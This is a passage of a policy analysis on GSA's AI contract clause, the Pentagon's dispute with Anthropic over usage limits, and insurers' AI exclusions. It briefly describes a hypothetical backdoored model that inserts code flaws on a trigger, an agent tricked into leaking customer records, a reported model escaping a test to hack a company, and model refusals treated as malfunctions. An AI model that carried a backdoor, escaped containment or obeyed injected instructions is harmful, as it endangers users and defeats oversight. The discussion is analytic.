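| Neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow the unbiased AI principles | Bans embedding partisan or ideological judgments | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | At any time |
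| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

Contractors' most persistent complaint was that GSA was making them responsible for companies they couldn't control. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that duties in the June draft would apply to developers, operators, integrators and service providers that might have no contract with the government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors integrate models they don't control. BSA, a software industry group, argued that contractors cannot pass duties up the supply chain to model developers.

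GSA responded by attaching the duties to the data, as the chip company Nvidia had proposed over the summer. Nvidia, which had an interest in the outcome because it publishes open models, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The change is reasonable if the purpose is to keep case files confidential, but it makes the clause a poor tool for influencing how developers train and test models, because that requires duties tied to who developed the model.

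Other objections concerned money and property. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft protected trade secrets and contractors' existing data, capped decommissioning costs, and gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed a narrower licence for the government but still wanted a phased timetable and less compliance work. The law firm PilieroMazza thought the June draft applied to fewer contractors but imposed much more detailed and enforceable obligations on those it covered. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

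The neutrality terms also drew complaints, including from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. GSA removed the list of unbiased AI principles from the final text. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. Contractors must still provide, on request, documents about how they test for compliance with the principles. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could use the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" to reject suppliers whose models' answers they dislike.

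The March draft also limited suppliers' ability to restrict how the government used their AI. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company behind the model. The draft said this didn't require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer could therefore presumably have kept refusals trained into the model, but not a separate filter that enforced its usage policy. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic, which had resisted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy.

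GSA probably dropped the ban on refusals from the final clause. The ban was part of the licence that GSA narrowed in June, and Will's detailed account of the final terms doesn't mention it. This evidence is indirect, and the binding text is the licence wording in RGO-2026-01. According to Wiley, the final clause still overrides any terms of service that conflict with it. If the ban is gone, a usage policy that forbids certain requests would conflict with the clause much less often.

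### Fully open and open-weight models

The final clause distinguishes two kinds of model that anyone can download. The developer of a fully open model publishes its architecture, weights, code, and training and testing data, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but not the training code and data. Most well-known downloadable models are open-weight. OLMo, from the US non-profit institute Ai2, is one of the few fully open ones.

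Contractors don't have to pass down the terms on origin, ownership and foreign control to the makers of fully open models or open-source components, but Will reports that this exception doesn't cover open-weight models.

The best argument for treating fully open models differently is that outsiders can inspect them more thoroughly. Suppose an agency suspects that a foreign developer has trained a model to insert flaws into code whenever a prompt mentions a particular government system. Investigators who have the training data can search it for examples that would teach this behaviour, while those who have only the weights mostly have to test the model and hope to find a prompt that triggers it. However, few buyers would search trillions of words of training data, so a developer can qualify for the exception even if nobody checks the data.

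PSC called the June draft's flow-down duties for open-weight developers unworkable. A developer that posts a model online may not know who uses it and has no reason to sign anything. The final definition of a subcontractor removes part of this problem by excluding developers that never handle government data. But the contractor may still need assurances about a model's origin, with nobody to provide them. Its easiest response is to choose another model. The rejected developer loses a user that may have paid it nothing, so it has little reason to change how it builds models.

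### What the requirements protect

The table groups the final clause's requirements by what they mainly protect.

| Main purpose | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Protecting government data | Limits on who may see the data; vetting of subcontractors; flow-down; 72-hour notice of violations; foreign-control terms |
| Accuracy and neutrality | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective; documents on the unbiased AI principles; notice of greater bias or worse performance; tests for bias, truthfulness and ideological content |
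| Protecting third parties | Notice of weaker guardrails; tests for safety |

The last row is generous, because both of its requirements exist for the agency's benefit. People outside the agency benefit only if a developer keeps its guardrails in place for every customer to avoid having to report a change. If an agency found that a model gave useful help with a cyberattack, the terms Will describes would not require it to warn anyone else. The March draft even classed the government's test methods as confidential government data.

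Rules that protect government data can also make it harder to detect misuse of AI models, which developers do partly by reviewing what people ask the models to do. GSA's March draft let people look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. It also barred developers from using the data to improve any model, so a developer could hardly have used conversations with agencies to train a better misuse detector. The final text gives security and support companies access to the data, but only as needed to perform the contract. Weaker detection probably matters little when a civilian agency uses a chatbot to summarise reports. It would matter more if an employee, or an intruder with an employee's login, used the model for an attack.

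A government could reasonably go further because, unlike a bank, it already has the job of protecting the public from cyberattacks and weapons. It could require tests for dangerous abilities as a condition of sale and treat public protection as part of what it is buying. GSA wrote its clause to safeguard data, as the title indicates, and left it to whoever defines the "safety" tests to decide whether they cover dangerous abilities.

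### European and Canadian rules

The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI purchasing offer more protection to people outside the contract. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission drew up the clauses and updated them in March 2025. The full version is for systems the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version is for other systems. Because the full version follows the Act, it requires suppliers to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and provide for human oversight. Suppliers must also help the public body explain individual decisions to the people affected, and the public body can audit suppliers' compliance.

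Suppose a city buys an LLM-based system that ranks applicants for public housing. Under GSA's terms, the supplier would have to protect the applicants' files and make reasonable efforts to ensure the model answers accurately. Under the EU terms, it would also have to investigate how the system might wrongly rank families too low, and address that risk before delivery. Those families are not parties to the sale, but the buyer makes decisions about them. Neither set of terms requires a developer to test whether the underlying model could help a stranger build a weapon.

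The EU clauses are also voluntary, and they leave liability and payment to the rest of the contract. GSA's officers must use their clause, which includes the cap on decommissioning costs. A small city that adopts the EU text can ask a supplier better questions, but it gains no bargaining power unless many other cities adopt the same text.

Canada regulates its own departments instead. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019, a department must complete an impact assessment before it uses an automated system to make or support administrative decisions about people. The assessment assigns the system to one of four impact levels. At the higher levels, the department needs outside review and a human must make the final decision. If a supplier's software is proprietary, the department must keep the right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case,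 and to let outside parties examine it. This right to test is narrower than GSA's, which officials can use at any time. GSA's clause does not require a prior assessment as Canada's directive does. M-25-21 requires one from US agencies, but only for high-impact uses.

### How US agencies treated Grok

Rights to test and suspend a model do little unless officials are willing to use them. Officials faced a test of that willingness with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, before GSA had written its clause.

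In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and praised Hitler. Wired reported the following month that GSA had been about to offer Grok to agencies alongside other companies' models but dropped it after the posts, and that the White House then told GSA to bring it back. In September 2025 GSA announced an agreement, running until March 2027, that let any agency buy Grok for 42 cents.

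A second failure came around the start of 2026, when users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and of children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked OMB to stop agencies from using Grok. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that officials at several agencies, including GSA, had raised concerns about Grok's safety. Meanwhile, the Pentagon went ahead with plans to put Grok on its networks.

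If Wired's account is right, xAI lost a federal sale because of the July posts, but only for about two months. The officials who buy software seem to have reacted as a cautious company would, and then their superiors overruled them. It is hard to know how far this applies to other developers, because Musk had worked in the White House until a few weeks before the posts, and a supplier without such connections might have waited much longer to return. It also isn't clear that GSA's new clause would have changed the result. GSA already had the power to decline to offer Grok, and used it. The clause would have let GSA test the model and suspend it, but wouldn't have required GSA to do either.

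The low price also weakened the government's position. GSA made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic at $1 an agency. A developer that sells at such prices presumably hopes for larger contracts later and for the reputation that comes with government use, so a suspension would threaten those hopes but almost none of its current income. The clause's financial penalty would hardly matter either, because its cap depends on the size of the order. For a 42-cent order, a contractor would have to pay at most about ten cents towards removing the model.

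## When a government buyer asks for fewer restrictions

A buyer can also use its purchasing power to press a developer to remove its restrictions. In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let the US military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The government then went much further than taking its business elsewhere, labelling the company a risk to national security and trying to stop other companies from dealing with it.

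### From the 2025 agreement to the designation

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200m. Anthropic's military usage policy was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 the military policy allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always ruled out the two uses at issue. Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the Pentagon originally accepted Anthropic's restrictions.

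That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and officials asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request general policy in a memo that required "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) quotes a further instruction to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In the memo, Hegseth also accepted "the risks of imperfect alignment" in order to move fast.

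Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two refusals. He argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, the company worried that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5pm on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Claude endangers national security, while invoking the Act implies that national security depends on it.

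Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. Its factual basis was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

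### The terms that rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's announcement. According to Tillipman, the published wording allows any lawful use and refers to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. By March 2 OpenAI had announced extra terms that bar the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and require a new agreement before the Pentagon's intelligence agencies can use it. OpenAI says that it runs the models only in the cloud, controls its own safety software and keeps staff with security clearances involved.

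On paper, OpenAI got much of what Anthropic wanted. The main difference is who decides what the limits mean. Anthropic reportedly wanted outright bans that it could enforce, while OpenAI's limits depend on laws and policies that the government interprets. Suppose the Pentagon asks a model to map a foreign group's contacts and the result includes profiles of thousands of Americans. Officials could argue that they hadn't "intentionally" used the model for domestic surveillance, and that the work was lawful.

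The evidence on Google and xAI is less direct. The January memo applied to every supplier of AI services, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would effectively say "We'll do whatever you want". That is a rival's prediction and doesn't establish what xAI signed.

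### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and a different court reviewed each designation. The courts disagreed on almost every important point.

| Question | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by 2–1 (September 25, 2026) |
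| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon saw as essential |
| Was there a supply chain risk? | No, because nothing suggested sabotage | Yes, with "ample support" |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |

Under Section 3252, a supply chain risk is the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that openly insisting on contract terms is nothing like sabotage. The evidence showed that Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, although Michael's memo had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly poison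 a future version, but they had no evidence that it planned to and conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The evidence included Hegseth's complaints about the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", the "very close" email, and the government's later talks with Anthropic about using Mythos, a newer model. The ruling blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. It also struck down Hegseth's order to military contractors, which the government admitted had no legal basis. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

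The split may be partly due to the 2018 act's broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

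Lin's finding about access doesn't fully answer this argument, because a model can refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic intervening. But the argument also applies to other developers. OpenAI has restrictions too, and it says it controls safety software that runs while the military uses its models. That gives it more technical power to block a request than Anthropic had. In one known refusal, in 2025, Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This was less alarming than it sounds, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

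Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fit the 2018 act's definition of a supply chain risk, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing she called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice by the company.

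On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling instead of on what Congress said about the threats it had in mind. The case was still open in November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear it. Morse bases this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

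In the meantime, Anthropic is barred from Pentagon systems but can sell to most other customers. The same appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained that the designation barred Claude only from Pentagon work on covered systems, and that military contractors could still do other business with Anthropic.

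### The best case for each side

A commander can't plan an operation around a tool if its supplier may object halfway through. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. Even a clear ban can be hard to apply. A system that shoots down incoming aircraft may have to fire before a person can approve each shot, and the military wouldn't want to argue with a software company about whether that counts as lethal autonomous warfare. Officials, unlike a company's executives, also answer to voters. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier can't become embedded in military systems and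 also keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

The argument gets stronger as the military depends more on the supplier. Tillipman cites Washington Post reporting that by March 2026 Claude was proposing targets in the war with Iran.

Anthropic's case starts from what a developer knows about its own product. The company had trained and tested Claude and didn't think it was reliable enough to choose whom to kill. Suppliers decide what they will sell all the time, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch. Its bans had been in place for two years without officials treating them as a security problem, and Amodei said that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. (Michael disputes this on the basis of a question that an unnamed Anthropic executive asked another supplier about one operation. Amodei told the Pentagon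 that Anthropic had no objection to that use.)

These two positions are mostly compatible. A military that can't accept a supplier's conditions has good reason to stop buying from it, and a supplier that objects to a use has good reason not to sell. Neither reason justifies ordering an army boot supplier to stop using Claude for payroll. Rosen notes that the Pentagon could instead have ended the contract or held a new competition for it.

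### Why contracts are a poor substitute for law

The United States is settling questions about surveillance and lethal force in individual contracts, which bind only the parties that sign them and don't go through public debate in Congress. Tillipman thinks this is the deeper problem, and that arguing over whether the Pentagon or Silicon Valley should control military AI misses it.

The government is also the first to decide what "lawful" means, and often the only one to decide before the model is used. Both sides may agree on what the law allows, but officials can later adopt a different interpretation and act on it. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier that disagrees usually has to keep working and file a claim, which may bring it money months or years later. By then the military has already used the model in the disputed way.

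The supplier's position may be even weaker under an "other transaction", the type of agreement that Anthropic signed in 2025. The normal procedure for contract disputes doesn't apply to these agreements, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. If the model reaches the military inside another company's product, the developer may not be a party to the contract that governs its use.

The right to terminate doesn't solve the problem either, because it lets a supplier withdraw its model only after a use it objects to, and the government may not allow even that. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

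Technical safeguards are more promising because they can stop a use before it happens. But OpenAI's agreement allows any lawful use and also lets OpenAI run software that may block some lawful requests. Tillipman asks which term would prevail, and reads the January memo's wording about "usage policy constraints" as a sign that the Pentagon would object to the software blocking lawful requests. Altman said officials might tolerate the safeguards to get good models, "even if our safety stack annoys them". If so, the safeguards will last only while OpenAI's models are good enough for officials to accept the annoyance.

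Legislation is the obvious alternative to contract terms, but Rosen shows that there is little of it. The main US rule on testing autonomous weapons is an internal Pentagon directive, which the department can change without Congress. A developer that waited for better laws might wait for years while the military used its models, so contract terms may still be worth having. Anthropic's refusal at least made the disagreement public. But a term that one company negotiates doesn't limit how the military uses another company's model.

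### Limits on use and safeguards against failure

The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on use, but it also paid close attention to whether Claude worked, so its position does not show that it opposed safety in general. A limit on use prevents people from doing certain things with a model that works properly, while a safeguard against failure makes the model less likely to do something nobody asked for.

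The military has strong reasons to demand reliability, because it suffers directly if a model gives soldiers bad information. Before the military deploys a new version of Claude, the Pentagon and cloud companies test its security and its responses to prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare the results with those of other models and of people. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work.

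The two bans, by contrast, were only promises in the contract, so dropping them would not have changed the model. Commercial versions of Claude have software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. On the version for national security customers, the monitoring software can't block anything or report to Anthropic, so the company couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do or stop it.

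Limits on use can make up for weak safeguards against failure. A model that picks the wrong target once in a thousand times may be too unreliable to fire on its own but acceptable if a person checks every strike. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was mainly a precaution of this kind, and the reason for it will weaken if models become more reliable. The objection to mass surveillance, however, would grow stronger, because better models would make surveillance more effective.

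The two categories also look different to the buyer. A developer may train a model to refuse a request to protect other people, but an officer who needs the answer sees the refusal as a malfunction, which is how Katsas treated it. A buyer that calls every refusal a defect could press developers to remove safeguards in the name of reliability, and the ban on refusals in GSA's March draft would have extended a similar demand to civilian agencies.

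Buyers push for a model that does what they want, which includes working reliably and protecting their secrets. This doesn't always mean pushing for safety, because a buyer has a reason to oppose a developer's restriction that protects someone the buyer wants to watch or attack.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The 2025 agreement was capped at $200m over two years, or $100m a year. Anthropic told the California court that if the government's wider measures all took full effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. If that means at least $2bn, the potential loss was at least 20 times the agreement's maximum yearly value.

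These figures are forecasts Anthropic made while asking a court for help. Lin suspended most of the measures on March 26, a month after Trump and Hegseth announced them. Reuters reports Anthropic's stronger claim that the designation has already cost it billions in lost business, but gives no breakdown. Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, while government lawyers argued in California that agencies hadn't yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

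The losses the California court could identify were smaller. Several agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, stopped using Claude within days. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, though it isn't clear how many left.

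Some government use later returned. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos. This doesn't show that sales recovered, because Anthropic was providing some of its cybersecurity help to national security customers for free.

Anthropic also gained users. The boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, according to Tillipman, but most people who download a free app don't pay for it. Government lawyers pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave this evidence little weight because the court had blocked most of the measures by then. Demand for AI was also rising quickly, so it's unclear from the growth whether the dispute won Anthropic more business than it lost.

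### Whether a large buyer can set the terms for everyone

The Pentagon didn't get Anthropic to drop its bans, but it quickly found a competitor that accepted "any lawful use". That supports a limited version of the claim that a large buyer can impose its terms on an industry. If several developers have good enough models, the buyer needs only one to agree, and a developer that refuses gives up the sale without preventing the use. Altman's remark about xAI suggests that OpenAI knew this.

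It is less clear that pressure from the Pentagon changed what OpenAI was willing to do. OpenAI might have accepted the clause without any threat to Anthropic. It also got more than a promise to obey the law, and it tightened the surveillance terms after its employees and users objected. A developer also has to keep its researchers and other customers, who can push for tighter restrictions.

The designation raises the stakes because it lets a buyer threaten sales to other customers. Take the invented developer from earlier sections, which earns $10m of its $100m revenue from federal agencies. If those agencies simply stop buying, refusing their terms costs it $10m a year. If they can also make their contractors stop, and those contractors provide another $30m, refusing costs $40m. Lin blocked the broadest version of this threat, but the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out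 of its contractors' military work over a disagreement about terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the decision leaves other contractors uncertain about what might count as a supply chain risk. (CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.)

Anthropic could afford to refuse the clause because most of its possible customers had nothing to do with the Pentagon. A small company that sells mainly to defence contractors would probably have had to accept it or close.

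## How insurers cover, price and exclude AI risk

Insurers want fewer and smaller claims and, unlike the Pentagon, have no use of their own for a customer's model. They can reduce claims by requiring customers to take precautions or by excluding AI from coverage. In 2026 many large US insurers prepared to exclude it, while start-ups and a few specialist insurers sold policies that come with tests and conditions.

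### Which ordinary policies might pay

A company that has never bought AI insurance may still be covered for some AI losses, because ordinary business policies mostly describe kinds of harm, not the technology that causes them. The table gives a hypothetical AI loss for each of four common policies.

| Policy | What it normally covers | An AI loss it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | Injury to outsiders, damage to their property, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation | A shop's chatbot gives bad advice about a heater, which sets fire to a customer's kitchen |
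| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | Clients' financial losses when a technology product or service fails | An AI bookkeeping tool miscalculates a client's tax, and the client pays a penalty |
| Cyber | Data breaches and the company's own costs after an attack | An attacker tricks an AI agent into sending out customer records |
| Directors' and officers' (D&O) | Claims against executives over how they ran the company | Shareholders sue because executives exaggerated what the company's AI could do |

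These policies overlap. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that a company accused of overstating its AI might claim under its D&O or cyber policy, and that a privacy dispute over biometric technology might come under cyber, technology E&O or general liability. If someone hacks an AI system, cyber and technology E&O policies may fit best, according to Covington's *How Insurance Policies Can Cover Generative AI Risks* (2023). They can pay for lost income, forensic experts, lawyers and claims over leaked data.

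The engineering firm Arup lost $25m to a fraud that used an AI-generated deepfake of its executives. Insuring against this kind of theft usually requires a separate crime policy, which most companies don't carry, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Why silent cover leads to disputes

Cover for AI losses is called "silent" when the policy neither includes nor excludes AI by name. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with the "silent cyber" problem of twenty years ago, when insurers discovered that standard policies covered hacking losses they had never priced.

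Silent cover does little for safety because insurers don't assess the AI risk they are covering, so a careful customer pays the same premium as a careless one. CSIS cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re that general liability insurers don't currently model or price AI risk. It also cites a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's of London insurance market in which insurers often couldn't tell whether a customer used AI at all.

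Nobody knows how much silent cover there is. In a July 2026 report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. The chief executive of Testudo, another start-up, told S&P Global that insurers are already paying claims under silent cover. Both companies sell explicit AI cover, so they benefit if insurers and customers worry about silent cover.

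The first dispute is over which policy should pay. If an agent deletes a client's files that it had permission to edit, the cyber insurer can argue that nobody broke in and the service was faulty, while the errors and omissions (E&O) insurer can argue that lost data is a cyber matter. Policy definitions written for people also cause problems. After an OpenAI model broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised them to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

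The lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan raise the further question of whether an AI tool's repeated error counts as one claim or many. For example, a law firm's AI tool might put the same mistake into 40 clients' contracts. For each claim, the firm's policy might have a $50,000 deductible, which the firm pays itself, and a $1m limit. If each client loses $40,000, the insurer pays $1m if this is one claim and nothing if it is 40. If each client loses $100,000, the insurer pays $1m for one claim but $2m for 40. The insurer and the firm could each argue for either reading, depending on the size of the losses.

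### What the exclusions remove

An exclusion removes a kind of loss from a policy's coverage. The most influential AI exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. Most US general liability insurers base their policies on forms that ISO drafts. Its generative AI exclusions became available in January 2026, and each insurer decides whether to attach one to a policy.

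The forms exclude coverage for harm "arising out of" generative AI. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the form for advertising injury, defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can "create content or responses", such as text, images or code. This definition may cover more than most people would expect. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that lets thousands of defective products through on a production line. Few people would call it generative AI, but an insurer might argue that its "pass" and "fail" outputs are responses.

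The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. If a builder asks a chatbot how to brace a garden wall, does the rest of the job without AI, and the wall falls on a neighbour's car, the insurer could refuse to pay. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes an insurance researcher who warns that the exclusion could apply even if AI did only a small part of a project.

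The other two forms are narrower. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, for instance when a toy shop publishes an AI-written advert that falsely calls a rival's toys unsafe. CG 35 08 applies to separate cover for products and finished work. It would exclude a claim from a customer who is burned after following a heater's AI-written instructions.

W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies (the last cover people who manage employee benefit plans). It excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. The shareholder lawsuit in the table above would no longer be covered. Because the exclusion includes "alleged" use, a client suing an accountant over bad advice could trigger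 it by claiming that the accountant used AI, even if the accountant didn't. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to spot AI content made by someone else, for example when a magazine prints a freelancer's AI-written story.

Other insurers besides Berkley have policy wording that excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI (quoted in Dubose and Van Houten, *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, 2026). It's unclear how far courts will enforce these exclusions. US courts usually read ambiguous exclusions in the policyholder's favour, and a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal said that as of July there had been no major case on the new ones.

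An exclusion can make a company more careful, since the company bears the whole loss. But no insurer tests its systems or offers it a discount for safer ones, and if the company can't pay all the damages it owes, its victims bear part of the loss.

### How widely insurers have adopted exclusions

By late 2026 many insurers had permission to exclude AI, but it wasn't clear how often they did so. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, up from zero in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that by April state regulators had approved over 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway are among those that filed.

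These numbers count filings, so they don't show how many customers have lost cover. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) relies on the same count. An insurer that files one form in 40 states could account for 40 records without attaching the form to any policy. AIG obtained the option to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to use that option. In July, one of the people who wrote Verisk's forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, describes CG 40 47 as only beginning to appear on policies.

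*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell underwriters evidence about AI risk, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. That is probably true of the standard forms, though Kenneally has a commercial interest in saying so.

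Insurers can also limit cover for AI losses instead of excluding them entirely. Under a sub-limit, a $5m cyber policy might pay no more than $250,000 for a loss involving AI. Competition may slow the spread of exclusions, because a business that uses AI everywhere has good reason to prefer an insurer that still covers it. Verisk, meanwhile, confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

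### Policies that expressly cover AI

Companies seem to want affirmative cover. In a 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Their answers did not commit them to buying it, however.

The company named on an AI policy often doesn't pay the claims. Armilla and Testudo choose customers and write policies on behalf of other insurers, which bear the losses. Armilla's backers include the Lloyd's insurers Chaucer and Axis. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, describes two products: a performance guarantee for companies that sell AI, backed by a group of reinsurers, and liability insurance for companies that use it. Apollo, Atrium and QBE back Testudo, and Atrium puts the maximum cover at $9.25m per customer.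 According to Coverager's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity with Atrium and QBE*, the policy covers legal costs and damages when outsiders make claims over AI-generated output.

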